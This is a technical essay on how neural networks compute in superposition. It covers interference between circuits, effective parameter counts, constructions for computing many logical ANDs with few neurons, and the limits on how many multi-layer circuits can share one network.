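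Suppose a neuron in an inactive circuit receives a total input of −0.1 when another circuit is active, so its output is zero. Suppose also that changing one weight by δ, where δ is between −1 and 1, adds δ to the neuron's input. The output stays at zero for every δ up to 0.1, including all negative values. If the input had instead been +0.1, the neuron would have passed the leaked signal on, and any change to the weight would alter the output.

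| Input to the neuron | Permitted share of the range at ε = 10⁻⁴ | At ε = 10⁻⁸ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (silent) | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| +0.1 (leaking) | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

The construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2* requires an inactive circuit's activations to stay at zero despite small errors in its input. This silence is a one-sided condition. It rules out a fixed fraction of the volume, which adds less than one bit to the description length here and doesn't change λ, though many such conditions could still add up to a large number of bits. Preserving a leaked signal is a two-sided condition that tightens as ε falls, so it adds a whole effective parameter.

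### Losing the ability to compensate

In the earlier example with two linked modules, letting the link weight w vary restored the lost free direction, because halving w cancelled the effect of doubling a. Superposition can block this kind of compensation.

Suppose that a layer represents T features in D dimensions, and that each reading of the layer is a weighted sum with D weights. If the strength of feature 1 doubles, the outputs stay the same only if each reading responds half as strongly to feature 1 and exactly as before to the other features. Weights that do this exist if the features' directions are linearly independent. But if the other features span the layer, the responses to them determine all D weights, so the response to feature 1 can't change. In the pentagon, the responses to any two of the other four features determine both weights of a reading, so no feature can be rescaled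 on its own. All the readings can compensate only if all five features are rescaled by the same factor.

This is a disadvantage of superposition, and the count of 40 free directions leaves it out unless the constraints include the responses to other circuits' features. ReLUs reduce it, because a reading that stays below zero doesn't have to be preserved exactly.

Higher-order terms can also reduce the number of free directions, but only in some cases. If the 60 constraints are smooth functions of the weights that restrict 60 independent combinations, the solutions near the trained network form a smooth 40-dimensional surface, and λ is exactly 30. The danger comes from constraints that coincide only approximately. Suppose that two circuits share two weights a and b, both equal to 1, and that the loss is

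L = (ab − 1)² + (a² + b² − 2)².

The first term is zero on a hyperbola and the second on a circle, and the two curves touch at the trained point without crossing. To second order they impose the same constraint, so the direction in which a rises and b falls appears free. The curves separate along that direction, and the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance from the trained point. This makes λ equal to 3/4, which means 1.5 effective parameters instead of the one suggested by the second-order approximation. Savings from constraints that circuits appear to share are therefore less certain than the basic count.

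### Many weak links instead of a few strong ones

Modules in the original argument interact through a few mediating variables, whereas a circuit in superposition may affect almost every other circuit, but only slightly. In *Circuits in Superposition*, each circuit gets a random set of directions, and the squared overlap between directions from different circuits averages about 1/D in the post's derivation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found overlaps of the same order for strongly represented features in a trained toy model. It adds that at most about D²/2 directions can be this close to perpendicular, and that with more directions some overlaps must be larger.

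An overlap of 1/√D can be treated as a link of strength w = 1/√D. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the cost of a link gives

γ = (1 − log D / log(1/ε)) · γ̃,

where γ̃ is again the cost of a link of strength 1. The cost is zero whenever ε is at least 1/D. For D = 10,000 the typical overlap is 0.01, which costs nothing at ε = 10⁻⁴ but half as much as a full link at ε = 10⁻⁸.

Suppose that 20,000 circuits each have one variable in this layer. They form about 200 million pairs, so at ε = 10⁻⁸ the penalties for superposition add up to 100 million times γ̃. If γ̃ is 1, that equals the number of weights in a dense layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. By this estimate, refining the resolution from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ raises the total penalty from zero to the number of weights in the layer.

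That sum is valid only if the links impose independent constraints, and here they clearly don't. Each circuit has 19,999 links to other circuits, all restricting the same variable. If that variable changes by Δ, each of the other circuits' readings changes by about 0.01Δ. The squares of these changes add up to 19,999 × 0.0001 × Δ², or about 2Δ², the same as for a single link of strength 1.4. The total is then at most 20,000 times γ̃, far below 100 million, but the links already contribute it at ε = 10⁻⁴, where each link on its own would contribute nothing.

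For random directions, the pooled strength is about √(T/D), which is greater than 1 whenever there are more variables than dimensions. Counting pair by pair can therefore exaggerate the total at fine resolutions and miss it altogether at coarse ones. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for some pooling in a footnote, where they say w could stand for the sum of a variable's weights into the other module.

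Links in trained networks also vary in size and purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call unwanted connections that come from superposition "interference weights". Researchers look for them among virtual weights, which measure the connection between two features and are computed from a weight matrix and the features' directions. Shi and colleagues report a language model feature whose intended connections and interference overlap in size. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified interference weights in a small trained transformer by their effect on the training loss, and found helpful and harmful weights at all magnitudes. A large link may therefore be interference and a small one may matter to a circuit, so a search for modules that relies on link strength alone could divide the network in the wrong places.

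### Circuits that are rarely active together

The behavioural loss is an average over inputs, so a link counts for less if it rarely has any effect. Suppose ReLUs remove all leakage into inactive circuits, so that a link of strength w between two circuits matters only when both are active. If both are active on a fraction q of inputs, a change Δ in the first circuit's variable adds q·w²·Δ² to the loss, which gives the link an effective strength of w√q. If each circuit is independently active on a fraction p of inputs, then q is p² and the effective strength is pw. The table applies this to a single overlap of 0.01 and gives the results as multiples of γ̃.

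| Loss resolution ε | Both always active | Each active on 10% of inputs | Each active on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Pooling changes these numbers too. If each of the 20,000 circuits is active on 1% of inputs, about 200 others are active whenever a given circuit is. Changing that circuit's variable by Δ then adds 200 × 0.0001 × Δ² = 0.02Δ² on the inputs where it is active, or 0.0002Δ² averaged over all inputs. The pooled link has a strength of about 0.014, which counts as 0.08 of a full link at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.54 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

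Sparsity also reduces the effect of the circuit's own output on the average loss. If a change of Δ in the variable changes that output by Δ, it adds 0.01Δ² to the average loss, fifty times what the leakage adds. For changes of up to 1, the circuit's own behaviour becomes visible once ε falls below 0.01, and its leakage only once ε falls below 0.0002. Between these two thresholds, the circuits have the same free directions as separate modules, even though they share neurons. In general, the lower threshold divided by the higher one equals the number of other active circuits divided by D, so the range between them is wide when few circuits are active at once.

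The range disappears if the inactive circuits don't stay silent. Without ReLUs to remove the leakage, all 19,999 other readings would count whenever the circuit was active, and the average penalty would be 0.02Δ², twice the penalty from the circuit's own output. The leakage would therefore matter at every resolution where the circuit matters.

These numbers also rest on the assumption that circuits are active independently, but real features often occur together. If two circuits were always active on the same 1% of inputs, q would be 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and the link between them would be ten times as strong. Elhage and colleagues found that training reduces this problem in small networks. They trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were active on the same inputs. The network represented the features within each set almost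 at right angles, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. When they trained networks on pairs of features that were never active together, the two features in a pair tended to point in opposite directions. These features overlap as much as possible, but when one is active, it only pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets that output to zero.

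## How can a layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

The estimates so far assume that circuits can share neurons and still produce correct outputs. The clearest demonstration that they can uses logical AND. A single neuron can compute the AND of two inputs x₁ and x₂ exactly, because if each is 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A network that used one such neuron for every pair of features would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

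In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed that a layer can compute far more functions than it has neurons if only a few features are active at once. Three of the four authors had posed the problem in a blog post earlier that year.

### Every pair from random subsets

Their network connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron's output is one less than the number of active features in its subset, or zero if there are none. The reading for the AND of two features is the average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

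Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset includes each feature with probability 5%. A subset then contains about 50 features, and each pair of features appears together in about 25 subsets. The table shows the expected readings when only features 1, 2 and 3 are active.

| Pair | Correct answer | Output of the neurons connected to both | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|---|
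| 1 and 2 (both active) | 1 | 1, or 2 if the subset also contains feature 3 | 1.05 |
| 1 and 4 (one active) | 0 | 0, unless the subset also contains feature 2 or 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 (neither active) | 0 | 0, unless the subset contains at least two of the active features | 0.007 |

All three readings fall on the correct side of 1/2. The errors are never negative, so they can't cancel each other. They stay small because each reading is an average over neurons, and only 5% of the neurons connected to features 1 and 2 are also connected to feature 3. Actual readings vary around these expected values, especially for pairs that happen to share few neurons.

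This layer computes about fifty ANDs per neuron, and its neurons can't be sensibly divided into modules. Each answer depends on about 25 neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 1,250 answers, so removing one neuron changes those answers by about 4% each.

For d neurons and m features, Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√d. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons, which is enough to make it very unlikely that any pair has too few. If at most s features are active, where s is fixed, the error in every reading is at most of order log⁴m/√d. A width of order log⁸m/ε² therefore keeps every reading within ε of the correct answer, on every input that satisfies the sparsity condition. (Here ε is an error in a reading, not the loss resolution.)

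This width grows more slowly than any power of m, but it can still be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. An ε of 1/4 multiplies that by 16, to 4 × 10¹¹ neurons, only slightly fewer than the 5 × 10¹¹ needed for one neuron per pair. The formula is a loose upper bound, and the example with 1,000 features uses far fewer neurons than the formula gives.

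The layer's width also excludes the weights needed to read out the answers. Averaging 25 neurons for each of 499,500 pairs takes about 12.5 million non-zero weights, though a later layer would need only the weights for the answers it uses.

### Overlapping inputs and random weights

In the example, each feature had its own input. In the middle of a network, a layer's inputs may themselves be in superposition, and then a neuron connected to many features also picks up interference from each of them.

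Suppose the features have random directions in d dimensions, so any two overlap by about 1/√d with a random sign. Ignoring logarithms, each neuron is connected to about m/√d features, so one active feature causes a total interference of about √(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5). This is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3). The abstract of the 2024 paper gives that width, but the corresponding theorem gives a smaller one, √m, again ignoring logarithms.

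Random weights can achieve the smaller width. Hänni and colleagues show that an untrained layer with random Gaussian weights makes every pairwise AND readable, even when m is as large as any fixed power of d. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one adds the outputs of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the neurons where they have opposite signs. If only one feature is active, the two sums cancel on average. If both are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group of neurons and partly cancel in the second, which leaves a positive total.

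The remaining error is of order 1/√d. With 10,000 neurons and no other active features, the error is typically about 4% of the correct reading. So an AND may be readable from a layer's activations even though nothing trained the layer to compute it. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a concept in a network's activations with a linear probe is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

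### Stopping errors from building up

A layer that provides ANDs also provides other logical functions, because any Boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs, some of which may have more than two inputs. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is active" is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Functions that take many steps need ANDs of so many inputs that a single layer becomes impractical. A deeper network can compute one step per layer, but each layer's errors feed into the next.

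Linear readouts can't avoid these errors, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the exact lower limit on their size. Suppose F features share d dimensions, and each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1. Then the squared response of a readout to another feature, averaged over all such pairs, is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the root mean square response is at least about 0.01. An error of that size is harmless in a single readout, but a neuron in the next layer may add up thousands of them.

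Hänni and colleagues remove the errors with an extra layer that relies on every feature being either 0 or 1. The layer adds each feature, with weight +1 or −1, to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons. Without errors, each neuron's total would be a whole number. Small errors move it slightly off, and a staircase function made of several ReLUs rounds it back. One step of the staircase is

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3),

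which gives exactly 0 for any x below 1/3 and exactly 1 for any x above 2/3. A reading of 0.2 becomes 0, and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1.

Some error remains because features active at the same time may share neurons. But two random sets of this size have few neurons in common, so averaging over a feature's set reduces the error to about √(s/d).

Rounding works only if the total error in a neuron stays below 1/3. For a fixed s, each neuron sums about m/√d readings, each with an error of about 1/√d and a random sign. The total error is again about √(m/d^1.5), so m can be at most about d^1.5. A network of width d can therefore emulate a Boolean circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer by alternating AND layers with error-correction layers. The circuit's depth L can be any polynomial in m, and the network needs 2L layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 neurons per layer are enough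 for a million features per layer.

The full formula for the width is m^(2/3)·s², again up to logarithms. If ten features are active in each layer, s² is 100 and the required width rises from 10,000 neurons to a million, so superposition saves no neurons at this size. The result covers only circuits with at most s active features at every step, and it allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the published argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

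There is weak evidence that trained networks also correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output.

### The cost of choosing which functions to compute

A network that computes every pairwise AND doesn't have to select which ones to compute. But a trained network has to compute particular functions and send each result to a particular place, and its parameters have to specify both. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing m′ chosen ANDs requires at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. If the network consists of a few square weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per parameter, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons per layer.

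The proof counts the functions that the network might have to compute. A network can output the ANDs of m′ pairs of features in m′! different orders. If Alice and Bob have agreed on an architecture, Alice can tell Bob which order she has chosen by sending him the parameters of a network that outputs the ANDs in that order. Bob finds the order by running the network on m′ test inputs, each with only the two features of one pair active, and noting which output switches on. For almost all orders, the parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs.

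The argument holds for any activation function and any way of connecting the neurons. It also holds if the network is wrong on a fraction δ of the test inputs, as long as δ is below one half, because Alice can use only orders that differ enough for Bob to tell them apart despite the errors. At least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! such orders exist, so a network that fails on 10% of the test inputs still needs about 14.5 million bits.

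Much of this requirement comes from the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, the parameters only have to specify which pairs the network computes. If the network makes no errors, this takes at least m′·log₂(P/m′) bits, where P is the number of possible pairs. For example, choosing a million ANDs from the roughly 50 million pairs of 10,000 features takes at least 5.6 million bits. If the network computes every pair, P equals m′ and the bound is zero. The narrow layers of Hänni and colleagues therefore don't contradict the lower bound. Shi and colleagues also attribute the apparent conflict to the difference between a fixed task and an arbitrary choice of outputs.

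### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their lower bound, with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. It assigns each output a random set of neurons, called a channel. The network sends both inputs of an AND to that output's channel, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU compute the AND as before. The next step averages over the channel, writes the result in a new random code, and removes the remaining errors with a threshold.

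Channels work well if each input feeds no more than the fourth root of m′ outputs, or about 32 when m′ is a million. An input that feeds more would need connections to too many channels, so it gets its own random set of neurons instead. The network reads the AND of two such inputs from the neurons their sets share, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. Inputs that feed more than √m′ outputs (1,000 in this example) also need non-overlapping codes, and an extra neuron blocks the false answers that would otherwise appear when two of these inputs are active together.

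The complete construction uses on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. It is exact on every input with at most two active features, so any number of these networks can be chained without errors building up.

The next table works out the formulas for a million outputs, with logarithms to base 2 and all constants set to 1.

| Task | Formula | Result for m′ = 1,000,000 |
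|---|---|---|
| Represent the outputs | log m′ | 20 neurons |
| Compute them: lower bound on neurons | √(m′ log m′) | 4,500 neurons |
| Compute them: lower bound on parameters | m′ log m′ | 20 million parameters |
| Compute them: neurons in the construction | √m′ · log m′ | 20,000 neurons |
| Compute them: parameters in the construction | m′ log² m′ | 400 million parameters |
| Compute them without superposition | m′ | 1,000,000 neurons |

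The constants can change these results considerably. With 16 bits per parameter instead of one, the lower bound on neurons falls from 4,500 to about 1,100. The figure of 20 neurons is also far too low for practical use. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies units that each read one AND from a shared random code and compare the result with a threshold. For a million features, ten of them active, its formulas imply that the code needs between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on how reliable the units must be and how their thresholds are chosen. These dimensions cover only storage, because each AND still has its own unit.

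The gap between representing and computing remains whatever the constants are. The number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, but by Adler and Shavit's bound, the number of freely chosen outputs they can compute grows no faster than n²/log n. For 10,000 neurons, the bound is about 7.5 million outputs if the constants are again set to 1.

### Fewer neurons, but not fewer parameters

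Superposition lets a layer use fewer neurons because the number of parameters limits how many chosen functions it can compute, and a square layer has far more parameters than neurons. A square layer of 4,500 neurons has about 20 million weights. With one neuron per function, most of these weights would be zero, but superposition uses them to compute more functions.

Superposition does not reduce the amount of information that the parameters have to hold. If a layer computes a million ANDs of 10,000 features with one neuron for each AND, specifying each neuron's two inputs takes about 26 bits, or about 26 million bits for the whole layer. That is already close to the minimum for a million ANDs in a fixed order. The construction in superposition needs only about 2% as many neurons, but its 400 million parameters hold at least as much information. In *Circuits in Superposition*, the limit on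 larger circuits likewise depends on the circuits' total parameter count, not their neuron count.

How much superposition saves also depends on what counts as a parameter. The layer with one neuron per AND has 10 billion entries when stored as a full matrix, and nearly all are zero. If every entry counts, the construction in superposition is much smaller, even though it takes at least as many bits to specify. Comparisons of effective parameter counts have the same ambiguity, because those counts include weights that have to be zero.

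### What the constructions assume

The constructions depend heavily on sparsity. Adler and Shavit's construction extends from two active features to v, but its width grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m. With three active features, that factor is in the hundreds. Ignoring constants, the example with a million outputs would need several million neurons, more than one per output. The construction would need fewer neurons than outputs only if m′ were much larger.

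Some limit on how many features are active at once is probably an unavoidable assumption. Adler and Shavit credit the computer scientist Ryan Williams with observing what would follow if a network had to work on every input, however many features were active. If a single layer of such a network could compute chosen ANDs with even slightly fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. This conjecture is a widely used assumption about how quickly an algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

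Hänni and colleagues doubt that all the features in real networks are sparse, or that they are all Boolean. The second doubt matters more for error correction. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.9 might be a 1 with an error or a correct 0.9, and rounding would turn both into 1. Deep networks with continuous features would have to control errors in some other way, or tolerate them.

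The proofs also don't show that training finds such solutions. They use weights that are designed or random, and readouts chosen with full knowledge of those weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks to compute all pairwise ANDs, limiting the number of neurons but allowing many parameters. Its networks did not come near the theoretical limits.

The lower bound is also limited in scope. It applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any member of a large family of functions, almost all of which need long descriptions. Adler and Shavit stress that it concerns what an architecture can express before training, not any single trained model. The functions that a language model learns are not an arbitrary choice from such a family, and regularities among them could allow a much shorter description.

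## How can many multi-layer circuits share one network?

The constructions for logical AND work on features that are either 0 or 1. Most computations take several layers and use continuous values, so a network can't remove errors by rounding. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq work out how many small networks that perform such computations can fit into one larger network.

Linsefors and Bushnaq take T circuits, each with L layers of d ReLU neurons, and embed them in a network with L layers of D neurons. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits have to share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any one input. The other circuits' activations must stay at zero even when their inputs contain small errors. They also assume that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

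### Copying each circuit neuron

Each weight matrix after the first is a sum of E_t w_t U_t over circuits t. E_t copies each of circuit t's neurons onto S neurons of the network, and the next layer's U_t averages those S copies. If another circuit disturbs one copy, the average changes by only 1/S as much.

Many circuits can share one network only if no two of them overlap on many neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq divide the network's neurons into d groups and put the copies of every circuit's first neuron in the first group, the copies of its second neuron in the second group, and so on. Neurons from the same circuit, which are often active together, therefore never overlap. Within each group, the algorithm spaces a circuit's copies evenly, using step lengths whose prime factors prevent any two circuits from sharing more than one neuron. It also reshuffles the positions at every layer, because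 errors would be larger if the same circuits always overlapped.

Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons per layer and has to run 5,000 circuits of width 10, two at a time. If circuits shared no neurons, only 1,000 would fit. If S is 10, each circuit uses 100 neurons per layer, and each neuron serves 50 circuits.

### How a leak comes back

Suppose all signals have size 1. About 500 other circuits share a copy with circuit A, and they pick up part of its signal when it is active. Each of them averages ten copies, only one of which is shared with A, so the false reading is a tenth of A's signal. With two active circuits (z = 2), the mean squared value of this overlap error across the inactive circuits is zd/D = 0.002, so the typical error is about 0.045. Active circuits have overlap error too, but only from the z − 1 other active circuits.

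The propagation error arises when the next weight matrix acts on these false readings. The matrix still contains the weights of inactive circuits, which turn the false readings into outputs. Most of the neurons that receive these outputs stay off, because only inactive circuits use them and the noise is too weak to switch them on. The neurons of active circuits have to let signals through, so they let noise through too. Each of these neurons receives noise from about 50 circuits, which adds up to about √(50 × 0.002) ≈ 0.32. Averaging over ten copies reduces this to 0.1.

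The propagation error can't occur in the first layer, because the designer is free to choose how to embed the inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq apply each circuit's first weights before combining the circuits, so the first matrix has no work left to do. From layer 2 on, every layer adds a similar amount of new noise to the active circuits. At layer l, the typical error is about

√((l − 1) · zTd²/D²).

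A toy model with a single computational layer never has to deal with this error, unless the experimenters add noise to its inputs.

Interference can also put a ReLU in the wrong state. Suppose a neuron's input should be −0.1, but interference of 0.3 raises it to 0.2. The neuron switches on when it should be off, and its output is wrong by 0.2, which is less than the interference. If the input should be 0.1 and interference of −0.3 makes it negative, the output is wrong by only 0.1. Linsefors and Bushnaq neglect this third error because the estimates for the other two already assume that interference passes through in full.

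The table gives typical errors for the example, with all constants set to 1. In the last column, noise passes freely between all circuits, which multiplies the error by √(Td/D) ≈ 2.2 at each layer.

| Layer | Active circuits | Inactive circuits | All circuits, if nothing suppressed the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
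| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.12 |

Errors in inactive circuits don't build up, because the silent neurons remove most of the noise at every layer.

### How many circuits fit

A typical error of 0.1 still allows much larger errors in rare cases. With 5,000 circuits, about 12.5 million different pairs could be active, which gives about 25 million chances for a circuit to go wrong. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the largest at layer 2 would be nearly 0.6.

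Because of the copies, an inactive circuit has an overlap error of at most z/S, or 0.2 in the example, even if it overlaps with every active circuit. More copies would lower this limit, but a very large S would force some pairs of circuits to share more than one neuron.

To keep typical errors small, T has to be well below D²/(zd²). Keeping every circuit accurate on every input reduces the limit by another factor of about z log T. The capacity is therefore

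T_max ≈ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

Doubling the width of the network quadruples this number but would only double the number of separate modules. Doubling the number of active circuits divides this number by four. The formula describes how capacity scales and doesn't give a usable maximum. In the example, it gives 250,000 circuits, but with that many, the typical error at layer 2 would already be 0.7.

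### The mistake in the first version

The original October 2024 post, *Circuits in Superposition*, used networks with a residual stream, a shared set of values to which each layer adds its output. Each circuit had a random set of directions in this stream. After each layer, the network read out every circuit's result separately and wrote it back along that circuit's directions. The post's noise estimate was right for one layer, but Linsefors calculated that writing results back this way would make the noise grow too quickly over several layers. Bushnaq then suggested a different embedding, which led to the 2025 construction.

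The main conclusion still holds, that the number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights, not the number of neurons. But the required number of parameters, which was proportional to the number of active circuits in the 2024 formula, is proportional to the square of that number in the 2025 worst-case bound.

Two of the 2024 post's tentative suggestions don't depend on the faulty calculation. One is that a circuit's layers don't have to line up with the network's layers, so someone who examines a single layer might see many half-finished computations. The other is that a circuit doesn't need to represent its variables as single directions. It could occupy a subspace that is only occasionally active and use any code there.

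### A hand-coded test

In *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq describe a network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit holds a two-dimensional vector and rotates it at every layer by an angle chosen at random for that circuit. A plain rotation would pass on small errors even when the circuit was inactive. Each circuit therefore also has an on-indicator α, which should be 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise, and the vector passes through only if α is high enough. At each layer the circuit recomputes the indicator as

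ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which is exactly 0 for α below 0.25 and exactly 1 for α above 0.75. The indicator and the vector take two neurons each, so d is 4.

The construction needed some changes to work with these circuits. The circuits all compute their indicators in the same way, so their weights are correlated and interference could add up systematically. To prevent this, Linsefors and Bushnaq embedded the circuits' average weights separately and balanced them so that interference between circuits averages to zero. They also realised that active circuits must not amplify errors relative to the signal, an assumption the earlier post needed but did not state.

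The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and six copies of each circuit neuron. It contained 557 circuits, the most the algorithm could place, compared with the 250 that would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. Each active circuit had to perform five rotations in a row. The table shows the number of rotations for which the error stayed below 1, the level at which a circuit does no better than guessing the mean.

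| Circuits active at once | Average error below 1 | Every circuit's error below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first four rotations | first two rotations |
| 2 | first three rotations | first rotation only |
| 3 | first three rotations | none |

The theory predicted errors well while they were small, but they then grew much faster than predicted. With one active circuit, the post's formula gives a typical error of about 0.17 at the fifth rotation, but by then the real network did no better than guessing.

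Linsefors and Bushnaq think the trouble starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits. If an inactive circuit overlaps with one active circuit, its indicator reads 1/6 (about 0.17), which is below the threshold of 0.25. If it overlaps with two active circuits, its indicator reads 0.33 and the circuit begins to switch on. If overlaps are independent, this happens to roughly ten of the 555 inactive circuits whenever two circuits are active. Their neurons then let in more noise, which switches on more circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this breakdown a "seizure".

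One of the researchers later commented that the method works when Td²/D² is below about 0.004. For the network they tested, that means at most 250 circuits, exactly as many as would fit without sharing. Sharing helps only in wider networks. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the same limit would allow 4,000 circuits, four times as many as separate modules would allow, although the limit probably varies with the kind of circuit.

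### One active circuit and no noise

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) avoids noise altogether by allowing only one active circuit at a time. The construction divides each layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns every circuit an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The circuit's data alternates between the two blocks from layer to layer, starting in block i. The weights between the two blocks are the circuit's own weights. At each step, a large negative bias silences every block except the one that should receive the data.

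There are (D/d)² ordered pairs of blocks, so D²/d² circuits fit, and they run without error. The network needs two extra layers to load and unload the data, and D/d + log₂(D/d) extra neurons per layer to keep track of which blocks are in use. Gibson tested a slightly less compact version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8, using 1,024 neurons for the data and 256 to identify the blocks. If each circuit had its own neurons, 1,024 neurons would hold only 128 circuits. The test covered single-layer circuits, but the output has the same format as the input, so in principle the steps can be chained.

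This construction shows that sharing neurons need not reduce a network's free directions. Each data neuron serves 128 circuits in each layer, but each weight between two blocks affects only one circuit, because on inputs for any other circuit either the sending or the receiving block is silent. One can therefore double a circuit's incoming weights and bias at a neuron and halve its outgoing weights without affecting the other 127 circuits. Each data neuron has a separate rescaling of this kind for every circuit that uses it, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron has only one.

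The construction needs a very restrictive set-up. The input has to specify which circuit to run, and the method doesn't extend directly to two active circuits. A commenter also pointed out a loophole in the problem itself. If the designer can choose freely how to embed the inputs, the embedding could include a coded description of the circuit's weights, and the network could be a general-purpose emulator that contained none of the circuits. Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up. Requiring the circuits to be very deep relative to the network's width would partly close the loophole.

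### Weak coupling as a condition for working at all

With several active circuits, a network can't eliminate noise as completely, so the modularity argument has to allow for some interaction between circuits. But a network stops working if its circuits interact too much. If nothing suppresses the noise, each layer multiplies it by √(Td/D), which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits together need more neurons than the network has. A deep network in superposition therefore has to keep its circuits weakly coupled, whether or not training favors degenerate solutions.

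In the example, two active circuits open only 200 of the 10,000 neurons to noise. This reduces the factor for noise passing from one inactive circuit to another from √5 ≈ 2.2 to about √(0.02 × 5) ≈ 0.3, so the noise dies out. The circuits still share neurons, so the neurons don't divide into separate modules. But the circuits have little effect on each other, which is the part of modularity that matters for free directions.

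A rough calculation shows how well this protects the free directions. Suppose all 5,000 circuits are active equally often, and someone replaces one circuit's weights with others of similar size. The circuit is active on one input in 2,500, and its output changes by about 1 on those inputs, which adds about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to the behavioural loss. On other inputs, the change alters only the noise the circuit passes to the active circuits, which adds something like 4 × 10⁻⁶. As before, the circuits have the same free directions as separate modules at loss resolutions between these two values. The ratio of the smaller value to the larger is zTd²/D², the square of the typical error at layer 2, so this range is wider when the network runs its circuits more accurately.

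Linsefors and Bushnaq also tentatively predict that each circuit in such a network will use only a small fraction of the neurons. An active circuit has to keep its neurons open, and any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. If every circuit used half the neurons, two active circuits would open about three quarters of the layer. The factor for noise between inactive circuits would then be about 1.9, so the noise would keep growing. Linsefors adds that her very preliminary training runs may support the prediction.

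The prediction allows many neurons to be active at once. About 20% of the neurons in GPT-2 are active on a typical input, far more than in the construction, but a pair of neurons can block noise even when both are on. The combination ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so small changes in x have no effect in either range. A network that used pairs like this in place of single ReLUs could have many active neurons without passing on noise.

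### Where the prediction could fail

Real networks may have ways of removing noise that don't require each circuit to use few neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions and shrinks low scores to nearly zero. Both are standard components of language models, but they haven't studied either in this role. The error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues are another option, but they work only for values from a discrete set, such as the on-indicators. A network could also compute at the start which circuits it needs and copy that information forward through the layers. This wouldn't help if later circuits depend on the results of earlier ones, which Linsefors and Bushnaq expect in real networks.

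Some evidence suggests that language models suppress noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed the activations in an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the output. Small changes had little effect. The models were more sensitive to directions that probably represent features, such as the average difference between matched sentences with "he" and "she", than to mixtures of two such directions. They were almost equally sensitive to random directions and mixtures of random directions. We would expect this if the models filter out interference but preserve features.

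The effect is small, though. With the fitted exponent of about 2.3, a change along an even mixture of two equally sensitive features must be about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. The experiment also doesn't identify the mechanism, so it can't show whether each circuit uses few neurons.

Correlations between circuits are another possible exception. The error estimates assume that interference from different circuits is unrelated, so that much of it cancels. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, networks can arrange them so that their interference is helpful. Suppressing such interference wouldn't help the network. But this result concerns networks that reconstruct their inputs, not circuits that compute something new. One of the 2024 post's authors has argued that circuits in superposition can't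 generally make their interference useful, and that if they did, superposition would be the wrong description of the network.

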